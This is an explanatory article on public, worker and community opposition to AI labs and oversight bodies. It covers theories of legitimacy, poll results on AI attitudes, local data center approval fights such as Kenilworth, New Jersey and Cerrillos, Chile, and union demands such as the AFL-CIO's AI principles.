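# Opposition to AI Labs and AI Oversight Bodies among Workers, Communities and the Public

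## What legitimacy means, who oversees AI, and how widely both are distrusted

Many workers, residents and voters do not accept that AI labs and AI oversight bodies should decide how the world builds and uses artificial intelligence. An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An oversight body is any institution whose job is to check AI labs, whether it belongs to the lab itself, the industry or a government. When this opposition turns into organised or electoral action, it is usually called backlash, a term that does not imply that the people involved are right or wrong.

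Some workers oppose AI companies because they fear for their pay or jobs. Some residents object to nearby data centers, which are buildings full of computers that train or run AI models and use a great deal of electricity and often water. Others fear that a future AI system could kill people on a vast scale. Most of these complaints concern harm, and a company can try to answer them with money, safeguards or a better product. But opponents also object that nobody gave these companies the right to make such decisions, or gave their overseers the right to approve them on everyone's behalf. This is a complaint about legitimacy, which a better product does not answer.

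### Legitimacy, and what people confuse with it

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that fear and self-interest alone cannot sustain lasting rule. People must also believe that their rulers have a right to command. They may believe this because things have always been done that way, because they are devoted to an extraordinary leader, or because they accept certain rules, and the offices those rules create, as legal. A modern regulator depends almost entirely on this belief in legality. For example, a restaurant owner lets the food inspector into the kitchen because of the inspector's office, regardless of who holds it.

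Legitimacy in Weber's sense is people's belief that those with power over them hold and use it rightfully. Because it is a belief, researchers can in principle measure it. Philosophers use the term "normative legitimacy" for whether the power actually is rightful. This is a separate question, since a population may revere a tyrant or despise a fair court.

The British political theorist David Beetham found Weber's definition too thin. If belief is all there is, a ruler with a good enough propaganda office becomes legitimate, and the investigator has nothing to examine except opinion. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) Beetham proposed looking at more than that:

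- whether the powerful gained their position, and use it, according to established rules;
- whether beliefs that both the powerful and the subordinate hold can justify those rules;
- whether the subordinate express consent through what they do, for instance by voting, swearing an oath or signing a contract.

AI labs do fairly well on rules. They raise money, buy land and sell services lawfully, although courts are still hearing disputes over the material used to train their models. Shared belief is harder to establish because many people think an owner may decide what to make and sell, and many, often the same people, think an elected government should make decisions that change everyone's working life. An AI lab's decisions are of both kinds. Consent varies, since a chatbot user has at least clicked on the terms of service, while a job applicant screened by an AI filter may not have agreed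 to any terms. Legal scholars such as Gilad Abiri question private AI power on grounds like these.

Trust, unlike legitimacy, is the expectation that an actor will behave competently and decently. A patient can trust a surgeon completely and still deny that the surgeon may operate without asking. Conversely, many taxpayers think the tax office is slow and clumsy but pay without doubting its right to collect.

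Popularity is also different from legitimacy. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered American voters from early March 2026, in which 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. In the same poll, 52% had a negative view of the Democratic Party and 51% of the Republican Party. People can dislike a party and still accept its right to govern after it wins an election, so a low rating for AI is weak evidence that they deny anyone's right to build it. Using AI doesn't amount to approval either, just as taking the only train into town doesn't amount to endorsing the railway's management.

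Political scientists also ask where legitimacy comes from. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process in between.

Input legitimacy depends on who decides. When an apartment block's elected committee bans barbecues on the balconies, residents who love barbecues go along with it because they had a vote. Throughput legitimacy depends on how the decision is made. The losing side in a match can accept a penalty from a referee nobody there elected if the referee openly applies the same rules to both teams. Output legitimacy depends on results. Hardly anyone knows who runs the local waterworks or how they choose the filters, but people rarely mind as long as the water is clean.

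Much of the dispute over AI is between people who appeal to different sources of legitimacy. When a lab points to new medicines and rising productivity, it is making an output argument. A critic can accept those benefits and still object that nobody voted for it, which is an input argument.

### The bodies that oversee AI

A reader who follows the news about AI will meet five kinds of oversight body. Their powers differ enormously.

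| Kind of body | Examples | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Company boards and safety committees | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee; Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A board can dismiss executives and stop a release. OpenAI's committee can hold a model back over safety concerns. Anthropic's trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of its directors. |
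| Voluntary accords | The promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023; those that sixteen companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 | Companies undertake to test their models, publish safety plans or share information about risks. The accords carry no penalties of their own. |
| Government testing institutes | The UK AI Security Institute; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Staff test models for dangerous abilities, often before release and by agreement with the lab. Neither institute can forbid a release on its own authority. |
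| The EU's AI Office | A part of the European Commission | It enforces the rules of the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |
| State and local authorities | California's attorney general; county boards, city councils and utility commissions across the United States | States can pass their own AI laws and sue companies that break them. Local boards grant or refuse the zoning and permits that a data center needs, and utility commissions help to set what it pays for power. |

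National governments also have older tools not designed for AI, such as export controls and competition law. A higher level of government can sometimes bar a lower one from making its own rules, which is called preemption, so American states can regulate AI only as long as Congress and the courts let them.

The powers in the table do not match what people worry about. A county board can refuse a data center but has no say over the model that would be trained there. The staff of a testing institute may know more about that model than anyone else outside the lab and still have no power to stop it. For someone who opposes AI itself, the nearest official with the power to refuse anything is often the one who handles building permits.

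### How many people are worried, and about whom

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, set out the results, in per cent:

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
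|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 |

Concern rose from 37% to 52% in five years, but nearly all of the increase came between Pew's December 2022 survey, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its next one in the summer of 2023. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records that the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and that Pew later changed the wording. That change cannot explain the jump, because the 2022 survey already used the new wording and its result was almost the same as in 2021.

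The national figure has hardly changed since 2023, and the differences are about the size of the sampling error, which was 1.8 percentage points in June 2026. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points, from 59% to 47%, among those aged 50 to 64. So if American opposition to AI became louder and better organised after 2023, a growing number of worried people is a poor explanation. People may worry more intensely, different people may be worrying, or worried people may have found something to do about it. Pew's question is little help here because it records which feeling is stronger, not how strong it is.

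Whether American attitudes toward AI appear to be changing or stable depends on the survey question. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly four in ten American adults thought that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Attitudes had been improving for two years before that increase.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest figures on confidence in the government and AI companies, from a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. A smaller share, 59%, had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That share was the same as in 2024, although by 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than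 Republicans about both the government and the companies. In the Bentley-Gallup poll, only 27% said they trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

Many of the same people use the technology. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (on a slightly different question), and 24% used them daily. Users reported gains more often than losses, with 30% of all adults saying that chatbots help their productivity and 5% that chatbots hurt it. Yet 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and 40% expected it to be bad for society over the next twenty years, against 16% who expected it to be good. The split was much closer for their own lives, at 31% to 23%. Many Americans seem to find AI useful but dislike its effect on the country.

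According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 60% of the adults who do not use chatbots cite a lack of interest, so the other half of the population should not be counted as boycotters.

#### Britain

British opinion looks similar. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) describes a YouGov poll from autumn 2026 in which 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies. Among people who do not use AI, 76% had a negative view, while 41% of daily users had a positive one. A single poll cannot show whether using AI improves people's view of the companies or people who already like them use AI more. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Both industries nevertheless operate legally, under heavy regulation.

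In Britain, as in America, dislike of AI and use of it are both common. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite concern about privacy and trust, while King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies altogether. Worry now seems to be affecting behaviour slightly. In an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four said that they had stopped using AI or cut down because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Most of them had only cut down, and people's accounts of their own habits are not very reliable.

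Official statistics show the direction more clearly. Britain's national statistics office, the ONS, has asked adults since November 2023 whether they agree that AI will benefit them. The share who agree has barely changed, from 38% then to 36% in June 2026, but the share who disagree has almost doubled, from 14% to 27%. The share who neither agree nor disagree has fallen from 47% to 37%.

#### Where attitudes are warmer

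People in much of Asia are more positive about AI than people in Europe and North America. The *Ipsos AI Monitor 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that 64% of respondents in the Asia-Pacific region said AI excites them and 39% said it makes them nervous. The figures were 39% and 56% in Europe, and 47% and 50% in North America. An average of 55% across the 32 countries thought AI has more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 37% in Germany. Even so, 63% of respondents worldwide said they use AI tools whose results they do not always trust.

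Concern about AI tends to be higher in wealthier countries. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries. In the median high-income country, 40% of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% in the median middle-income country. Excitement was rare in both groups, at 14% and 13%. The lower concern in middle-income countries may partly reflect less familiarity with AI. In the median middle-income country, 28% of adults had heard nothing at all about it, compared with 9% in the median high-income country.

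*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that around seven in ten or more South Koreans, like Americans and Australians, expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. Yet South Korea is unusual in that only 18% of its people are more concerned than excited about AI, according to *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026), so expecting AI to cost jobs evidently does not by itself make people dread it.

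These surveys can seem to contradict each other, probably largely because they ask the question in different forms. Gallup polled 37 countries in 2026 and found that people with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew found little excitement anywhere that year. Pew asks people which of two feelings is stronger, and a large share answer "equally both". Ipsos lets one person report both excitement and nervousness, so its Asia-Pacific figures add up to more than 100%. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the same people often feel both.

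Trust in governments to regulate AI also varies widely. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers twelve places, most of them middle-income. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru.

### What such polls can show about legitimacy

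Very few of these questions are about who has the right to decide. Pew's long-running question is about feelings. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) is about competence, specifically whether AI companies can control their models and keep hackers from using them to get at confidential data. Academic researchers also tend to overlook the right to decide. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and sorted the field's vocabulary into perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust, with no category for legitimacy. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust.

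The 67% of Americans without confidence in federal regulation may have different reasons for their answer. Some may think that Washington has no right to regulate software. Others may accept that it has the right but expect the industry's lobbyists to write the rules. Still others may want strict rules but doubt that the civil service has enough engineers to enforce them. Only the first group denies the government's authority, but the poll counts all three together.

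British polls that ask what should happen with AI suggest that distrust of government oversight is more about competence than about the right to act. In the Opinium poll, 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less; 37% would pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and 18% would stop it altogether. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reported that two-thirds of the public in the King's College London study wanted close regulation of AI companies even if that slows development. People who give these answers assume that someone other than the companies may decide. The website *UK AI Compass* reports that 80% do not trust the government to manage AI and 85% want stronger government action. The site reads like advocacy, so its exact numbers deserve caution, but the combination is what one would expect from people who accept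 the government's right to act and have a low opinion of how it is doing.

Answers about trust also reflect general likes and dislikes that have little to do with AI. Pew Research Center found that in Peru, 57% of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. A better test of legitimacy would be to ask people whether they would accept a decision about AI that they disliked, on the grounds that the body that made it had the right to do so. Accepting only decisions they already agree with would not show that they recognise the body's authority.

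## The case that affected communities never consented

Some opponents of AI companies would reject even a sensible decision about AI if a company had made it. In their view, a few firms now decide what chatbots may say, which job applications a human reads and which towns will host data centers, and the public never gave them that power. They argue that making these decisions well does not give a company the authority to make them.

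### Abiri's argument

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) claims that AI systems already govern people by ranking what users see, filtering job applicants and sorting claims. Engineers judge such systems by whether they are accurate, safe and aligned, meaning that they pursue the right objectives. Abiri argues that meeting these standards doesn't settle who had the right to choose the objectives, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. He thinks social media already went through one when the public asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech, even though the platforms let far more people publish and organise than before.

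The first problem Abiri describes is opacity. Suppose a bank's model correctly turns down a loan application. The applicant cannot tell this decision from an arbitrary one, partly because the model's statistics are too complex for a lay person (and often for an expert) and partly because the company keeps the details as a trade secret. Abiri suggests that published principles, short letters giving reasons and a working appeal could be enough, without an explanation of every output.

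Someone can understand a rule and still object to who wrote it. Companies write rules on speech and access that affect people much as laws do. AI labs apply theirs earlier, through the guardrails and written "constitutions" that shape what a model will say to every user. People put up with laws they dislike partly because they recognise the institutions that made them and can get those institutions to change them. A company's rules have no such link to a political community. Abiri calls this missing element public authorship.

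Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to answer a complaint of this kind with its Oversight Board. The board works rather like a court, with a charter, appeals, reasoned opinions and something like precedent. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the suspension was indefinite, a penalty not found in the company's own rules, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper one. This was a real check on how Facebook punishes people. But the board could not explain why a company in California should decide whether an American president may address his followers, and any explanation would have settled little, because the board's own authority comes from Meta. Abiri accepts that such procedures make moderation less arbitrary, but objects that they can justify only how a company moderates, not why the company gets to decide. The same would be true of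 an AI lab's safety committee, however conscientious its members.

Abiri wants bodies that people already accept as lawmakers to make the important rules, in plain and stable language. He also wants anyone affected to be able to appeal to an impartial reviewer who can change the result. He does not conclude that the labs should close. In one version of his proposal, which he calls public constitutional AI, a legislature, regulator or similar public body would adopt the principles that steer a model. Anthropic currently writes such principles for its own models.

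The social media precedent is less alarming for AI labs than Abiri suggests. Billions of people kept using the platforms, so a company can apparently operate for a long time despite a legitimacy problem. Public authorship may also matter less to most people than to legal scholars. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which Chinese respondents saw policies as more legitimate when the policies had a legal form, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, and even when the policy was online censorship. He replies that legitimacy based on legal form alone is fragile, especially in democracies, where people expect more. That is plausible, but his article is theoretical and does not test it.

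### How a data center gets approved

A data center, unlike a chatbot's rulebook, usually needs some kind of public approval. The order of the steps varies between American states, and some projects skip one, but it often goes roughly like this:

| Step | Who decides | What residents tend to know | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase or lease | The owner and the developer | Usually nothing. The buyer may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, and local officials may have signed confidentiality agreements. | Nothing directly |
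| Zoning or a redevelopment plan | The elected council, on a planning board's advice | A legal notice, which may not mention a data center | Nearly everything, because the council can still rule the use out |
| Planning hearing on the detailed design | The planning board or the council | The first public drawings | Height, noise, screening and drainage. Refusal is difficult if the zoning already allows the use. |
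| Power and water contracts | The utilities, under state regulators | Little | Who pays for new lines and pipes, mostly through state politics |
| Tax relief and development agreements | The council, sometimes with a state agency | A good deal, sometimes because construction has begun | How much the town receives, and on what conditions |

Residents tend to have less influence over a project as they learn more about it. Laura Beth moved to rural Coweta County, Georgia, in 2023 and learned from a news article in early 2025 that a developer wanted to build more than 4.9 million square feet of data center space behind Beth's house. Shah (2026) reports in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S* that more than 8,000 people joined the Facebook group Beth set up in response. The county board approved the project 3–2.

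LaMonica McIver, a member of Congress from New Jersey, has introduced a bill that would require developers to disclose a proposed site at least 180 days before any definitive move toward building, according to Union News Daily's *As plans for an AI data center move forward, residents express concerns* (2026). The bill would also restrict public bodies from using confidentiality agreements to hide projects from residents.

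Existing zoning may determine whether a project can be built before residents get a hearing. If the zoning permits a use "by right", the owner is entitled to a permit as long as the plans meet the technical rules. In Olyphant, Pennsylvania, the borough approved a warehouse on a site in 2022. A later owner wanted to put seven data center buildings there, and in June 2026 sued to skip the special hearing that the borough required, arguing that the existing zoning already covered data centers. WVIA's *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* (2026) describes a three-hour meeting in November at which one resident after another asked the council not to settle. The council voted 5–2 to settle. The borough's solicitor said that a court might otherwise have let the developer build with no restrictions at all. Even a refusal may not be final. The Philadelphia Inquirer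 (2026) reported that when East Vincent Township, also in Pennsylvania, rejected a data center, the developer promised to appeal and argued that the township was obliged to allow one somewhere.

Opponents who object before a project is approved can win substantial concessions. In Hermantown, Minnesota, Google cut its plan from four buildings to three, capped their height at 33 feet, agreed to monitor nearby wells and withdrew a request for up to $80 million in property tax breaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote* (2026). The council then approved the project unanimously in October 2026. One member said the decision was "not about AI" and concerned only a land use application.

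That was a fair description of the council's powers, but many people at such meetings want to talk about AI. In interviews for the Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026), several people involved in local projects said that complaints had once been about things like noise and distance from homes, but had broadened within the past year into opposition to data centers in general.

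### Kenilworth, New Jersey

Kenilworth is a borough of about 8,000 people in northern New Jersey, where the drug company Merck once had its headquarters. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, is turning part of the old Merck campus into a $1.8 billion data center. Many residents say they heard about the project far too late, and their claim can be checked against the borough's records.

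According to the Borough of Kenilworth's *Authorizing Funding Agreement with CoreWeave, Inc. for Pre-Development Activities* (2025), the council asked in February 2024 for a study of whether the site was an "area in need of redevelopment", a legal status that lets a town negotiate with a chosen developer and offer long-term tax relief. The council granted the status in May and adopted a plan for the site in September. CoreWeave first leased a building there, then bought it along with about 27 acres for $322 million in 2025, according to New Jersey 101.5's *The NJ towns where furious residents are fighting giant data centers*.

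The Kenilworth Planning Board (2025) heard CoreWeave's application on 15 May 2025. The hearing covered the project's 31 generators, 29 chillers, round-the-clock operation and roughly 40 employees. The board invited public comment, nobody spoke, and the members approved the project 8–0.

The application carried CoreWeave's name and the words "data center", so nobody hid the project at that stage. The board had also posted its meeting schedule on a bulletin board and mailed it to two newspapers, one of which, the *Star-Ledger*, had stopped printing that February. The borough could meet its duty to give notice this way while hardly anyone learned of the meetings.

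That August the council agreed to take an initial $75,000 from CoreWeave to pay the lawyers, planners and financial advisers who would deal with the company on the borough's behalf. The arrangement saved taxpayers money, and the contract did not guarantee CoreWeave any particular result, but residents had no similar fund to hire their own experts. The Borough of Kenilworth's *Resolution Repealing and Replacing Resolution No. 25-129* (2025) records that all six council members voted in October to negotiate exclusively with CoreWeave's local entity. In November the board of New Jersey's economic development authority, NJEDA (2025), approved a state tax credit for the company with 11 votes in favour.

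Opposition became widely visible only in April 2026, eleven months after the planning vote. "I wasn't notified at all," one resident told News 12. An early petition had more than 1,500 signatures by 20 April, News 12 (2026) reported, and by late May a petition had almost 8,000, according to Union News Daily. The borough has about that many residents, so many of the signers presumably live elsewhere. Mayor Linda Karlovitch defended the project, saying that CoreWeave would pay for the transmission upgrades and that its closed cooling system would avoid continuous use of local water. Karlovitch also told News 12 that the company was filling the gap in jobs and tax revenue that Merck had left.

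The meetings that followed probably did more harm than good. News 12 reported that in April the planning board did not take up questions about the data center itself. In late May opponents packed borough hall for another planning meeting, but too few board members came to hold it. CBS News' *Meeting on AI data center in Kenilworth, N.J., called off, frustrating residents* describes police escorting some of the opponents out. Shore News Network's *Kenilworth Council Meeting Ends Abruptly Amid Public Debate* reports that the council ended a different meeting while people were still waiting to speak.

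Even someone who read the public documents and news coverage would have struggled to establish basic facts. The building that the planning board discussed has about 247,000 square feet, the council's October resolution mentions a data center of about 550,000, and news reports usually say 400,000. CoreWeave told the planning board that it would employ about 40 people, while News 12 reports that the state tax credit requires at least 100 jobs. These differences may have innocent explanations, such as later additions to the plan, but residents had to work them out for themselves.

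By December 2026 most of the undecided questions were financial. *City Pushes $1.8B AI Data Center Deal Before Residents Can READ IT* (Mark, 2026) says that the council was due to consider two agreements on 2 December that it had left out of the public agenda packet, and to hold a final vote on a 30-year tax deal on 16 December. The source is a blog's short notice for an activist livestream, so the claim about the missing documents needs caution. State law requires a public hearing before a council grants this kind of tax relief (New Jersey Division of Local Government Services, *Data Centers*, 2026), so residents will be able to say what they think CoreWeave should pay, though construction is already under way. New Jersey abolished its data center tax credit in August, but the environmental campaigner Jeff Tittel (2026) complained that CoreWeave would keep its $250 million award.

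### Cerrillos, Chile

Residents have made similar complaints outside the United States. In 2019, during a long drought, Google sought permission for a data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. Local activists read the environmental filing and found that the cooling system could take 169 litres of groundwater a second. They campaigned against the project as MOSACAT, but the environmental authorities approved it in 2020. Residents and the municipality challenged the approval, and in February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed it because the authorities had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google announced that it would start again with an air-cooled design.

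Opponents in Cerrillos had two advantages over those in Kenilworth. Before construction began, a public document stated how much water the data center would use, and years later a court was willing to reopen the permit. They won a different cooling system, but Google and the permitting authorities still decided whether Santiago should host the data center at all.

Citizens' groups in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam, where Google plans a much larger site, have protested about a lack of transparency as well as about land, water and power. A convention there in September 2026 called for a moratorium.

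### The protests of 18 July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most American opposition to data centers consisted of separate local disputes. On 18 July, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states, by Shah's count. Humans First, a right-wing nonprofit, had called the day of action. Its chair, Amy Kremer, a prominent supporter of President Trump, predicted a revolt on the scale of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009.

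Not everyone who came to the event in Kenilworth was one of Kremer's usual allies. A *New York Post* writer there remarked that the crowd seemed to be mostly "lefties", according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. Left-wing and environmental groups had been organising against data centers for months. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) describes a Seattle campaign that climate activists and the local Democratic Socialists of America began before any large project there was public.

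Many of the protests were about particular building projects, and protesters in Kenilworth chanted "We want water, not AI!" Some national groups want a general halt. Seth Gladstone of the campaign group Food & Water Watch told Engelfried that the boom had come so quickly that "the only adequate response is to press the pause button". A moratorium suits people who say that nobody asked them, because it allows time to consult them.

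Turnout is harder to judge than geographic spread. Only dozens of people gathered in Kenilworth, in heavy rain and wildfire smoke, far fewer than signed the petition. If the other events were similar in size, the 142 protests would add up to several thousand people across the country. The number of locations is better evidence that the grievance has spread than that it can draw large crowds.

### Whether elected councils already supply consent

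Defenders of these projects can say that the public has consented through its elected representatives, as it does to most things. No town asks every resident to approve every building. Voters elect a council, the council and its boards apply published rules at open meetings, and anyone who dislikes the result can sue or vote the members out. Kenilworth held such a meeting and nobody spoke. A landowner who follows the rules should also be able to rely on them when the neighbours dislike the project, since the same protection helps an unpopular church or a homeless shelter to open. Congress could have required a licence for powerful AI models, but elected politicians decided to leave companies free.

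On this view, a local veto over data centres would be less democratic than the present system. About half of American adults use chatbots, and the data centres that run them have to be built somewhere. If every town could refuse, a few hundred people at a hearing could block something that millions use, and developers would probably build wherever residents were too poor or too disorganised to object.

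The appeal to the many people who use AI is weaker than it looks, because using a chatbot is little evidence of how many data centers a person wants. In a Reuters poll from June 2026 that Shah cites, only a third of Americans approved of the pace of data center construction, and 14% were comfortable with a data center nearby. Reluctance to live next to anything large could explain the 14%, but it less easily explains the low approval of the pace of construction.

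Opponents also reply that the people affected often have no vote. The Texas town of Westlake approved a data center a few hundred feet from homes in the neighbouring city of Keller. Westlake expects about $5 million a year from it for the first ten years, but the Keller homeowners cannot vote in Westlake. They sued, and the settlement gave Keller noise limits, money and a contractual right to enforce some of the rules, according to CBS News' *Westlake approves agreement, clearing way for controversial North Texas data center*. The same problem exists in Kenilworth, where some of the most vocal opponents live in Roselle Park, Union Township and Westfield.

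Voters also can hardly have consented to a project they had not heard of when they elected the council, and by the next election it may be too late to stop it. In Trenton, Ohio, residents voted about 80% to 20% in November 2026 to limit the size of new data centers, but the developer of a project already under way said the result did not affect it, according to WCPO's *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* (2026).

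These replies make a good case for earlier disclosure and for giving neighbouring towns a say. They do not show that any one town should have a veto, and a state could provide both without giving a town that power. The replies also concern only buildings, not the rules that AI labs write for their models. The claim that nobody consented to those rules is weaker in the European Union, where an elected parliament has passed a law on general-purpose models, than in the United States, where the main evidence of consent is that Congress has not passed such a law.

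## The workers' case: who bears the costs and who decides

Residents who oppose a data center can usually at least speak at a council meeting, but most employees have no similar forum when their employer buys an AI system that will plan their shifts, score their work or do part of it. Unions complain that workers bear the losses from AI, in jobs, pay, skills and privacy, while the gains go mostly to the companies that make and buy it. They also complain that workers have no part in the decisions, whether an AI lab is designing a system, an employer is choosing one or a government is writing the rules.

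These complaints call for different remedies. Generous severance pay would reduce workers' losses without giving them a say in what gets automated. A seat on the committee that makes those decisions would give them a say, even if the committee then voted to automate their jobs.

An employer could argue that staff agreed to take instructions when they accepted the job, and can leave if they dislike the new software. This argument is stronger for a programmer with several job offers than for a 55-year-old truck driver. In the United States, a union contract is the main way for employees to get a formal say over technology, and Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) concludes that those without one "may be on their own". Most employees have no such contract. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official figures that put union membership at 3.7%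 in computer and mathematical occupations and 10% across other industries.

### The AFL-CIO's demands

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 American unions, launched its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out eight principles that address both complaints. To limit the losses, the federation wants advance notice of job cuts, income support and retraining for workers who lose their jobs, and consent and payment before anyone trains AI on creative work.

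To give workers a say, it calls for employers to negotiate with unions over new technology. Employers would have to tell staff what data they collect and get their opt-in consent. A person would have to review any automated decision about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring or firing, and the worker could appeal. Workers could also overrule an AI system on professional grounds without punishment, for example when a nurse thinks software has misjudged a patient.

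Only one of the initiative's principles is mainly about how AI gets built. It would require government-funded AI research to include workers and unions. AI labs pay for most of their research with private money, so this requirement would hardly affect them. The initiative would have a much larger effect on how employers may use AI models.

Congress has done little about workers' concerns over AI. Lauren McFerran, who leads the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, told Axios that federal progress amounted to "baby steps" and blamed the industry's lobbying budgets. The institute supports several bills, including the No Robot Bosses Act, which would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems for employment decisions, and the Stop Spying Bosses Act, which would require employers to disclose surveillance of workers.

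### The AFL-CIO's poll

In May 2026 the federation released a poll in support of the initiative. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports that David Binder Research questioned 1,164 registered American voters in mid-April, including 364 extra union members. Pollsters often add members of a small group so they can report on it separately, then give them less weight in the overall result. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives the sample as 1,588, but 1,164 fits the reported margin of error of 2.9 points.

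The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that 7% of respondents with jobs said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors their work, while 70% said it had not. When asked whether workers should know this, 94% said yes.

The 70% must include some people whose employers do not use AI to monitor anyone and so have nothing to disclose, which means it is not an estimate of secret surveillance. The 94% is believable, but such high agreement is easy to get when the question mentions no drawback to disclosure and few people would choose not to be told. Wording and sample still affect the result somewhat. In another poll for the AFL-CIO, by the firm Data for Progress, 85% agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them, according to The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*.

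In the same poll, unions scored 38%, the Democratic Party 17%, the Republican Party 10% and employers 6%. The AFL-CIO describes this as a comparison of who is most likely to protect workers from harm by AI, while People's World, a news site sympathetic to unions, presents the figures as positive ratings. Either way, unions had a clear lead but fell well short of a majority. A question about protecting workers suits unions, since that is their purpose, and a question about who is most likely to make AI useful might have favoured someone else.

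The results are too weak to be the "mandate to deliver" that Liz Shuler, the federation's president, called them. A poll's sponsor chooses the questions, and sponsors with other interests get different results. *2025 National Survey on Unions* (Spencer, 2025) describes a poll of 1,000 registered voters for the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, that found "strong public skepticism" of specific union-backed proposals on other subjects.

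Polling by Gallup, which is not an ally of the unions, supports the claim that people trust unions more than companies. Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,200 American adults in August. The *2026 Labor Day Fact Sheet* (2026) from the Economic Policy Institute, a union ally, uses Gallup's polling to show that even among Republicans, 52% approve of unions, and that unions lead big business in popularity by more than 16 points, the widest gap on record.

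The AFL-CIO's poll is decent evidence that Americans across party lines like these protections in principle, but it cannot show how many would still want them if they meant higher prices or slower services. Its most interesting result for the question of legitimacy is probably that slightly more people wanted a human in charge than wanted workers to have a say. People's World reports that 95% wanted a human to make the final decision on anything affecting an individual worker's employment, and 85% wanted workers to have a say in how technology is designed.

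### Why unions disagree

In March 2026 OpenAI and North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of American and Canadian construction unions, agreed to work together on training and on policies and permits for AI infrastructure. OpenAI put $1.5 million into training and recruitment, according to GBCA's *OpenAI partners with building trades to support AI infrastructure growth*. OpenAI estimated that its plans would need about 20% more skilled tradespeople than existed. In April NABTU announced a labour agreement for an Oracle and OpenAI campus in Michigan, which it expected to employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices (*North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*, 2026).

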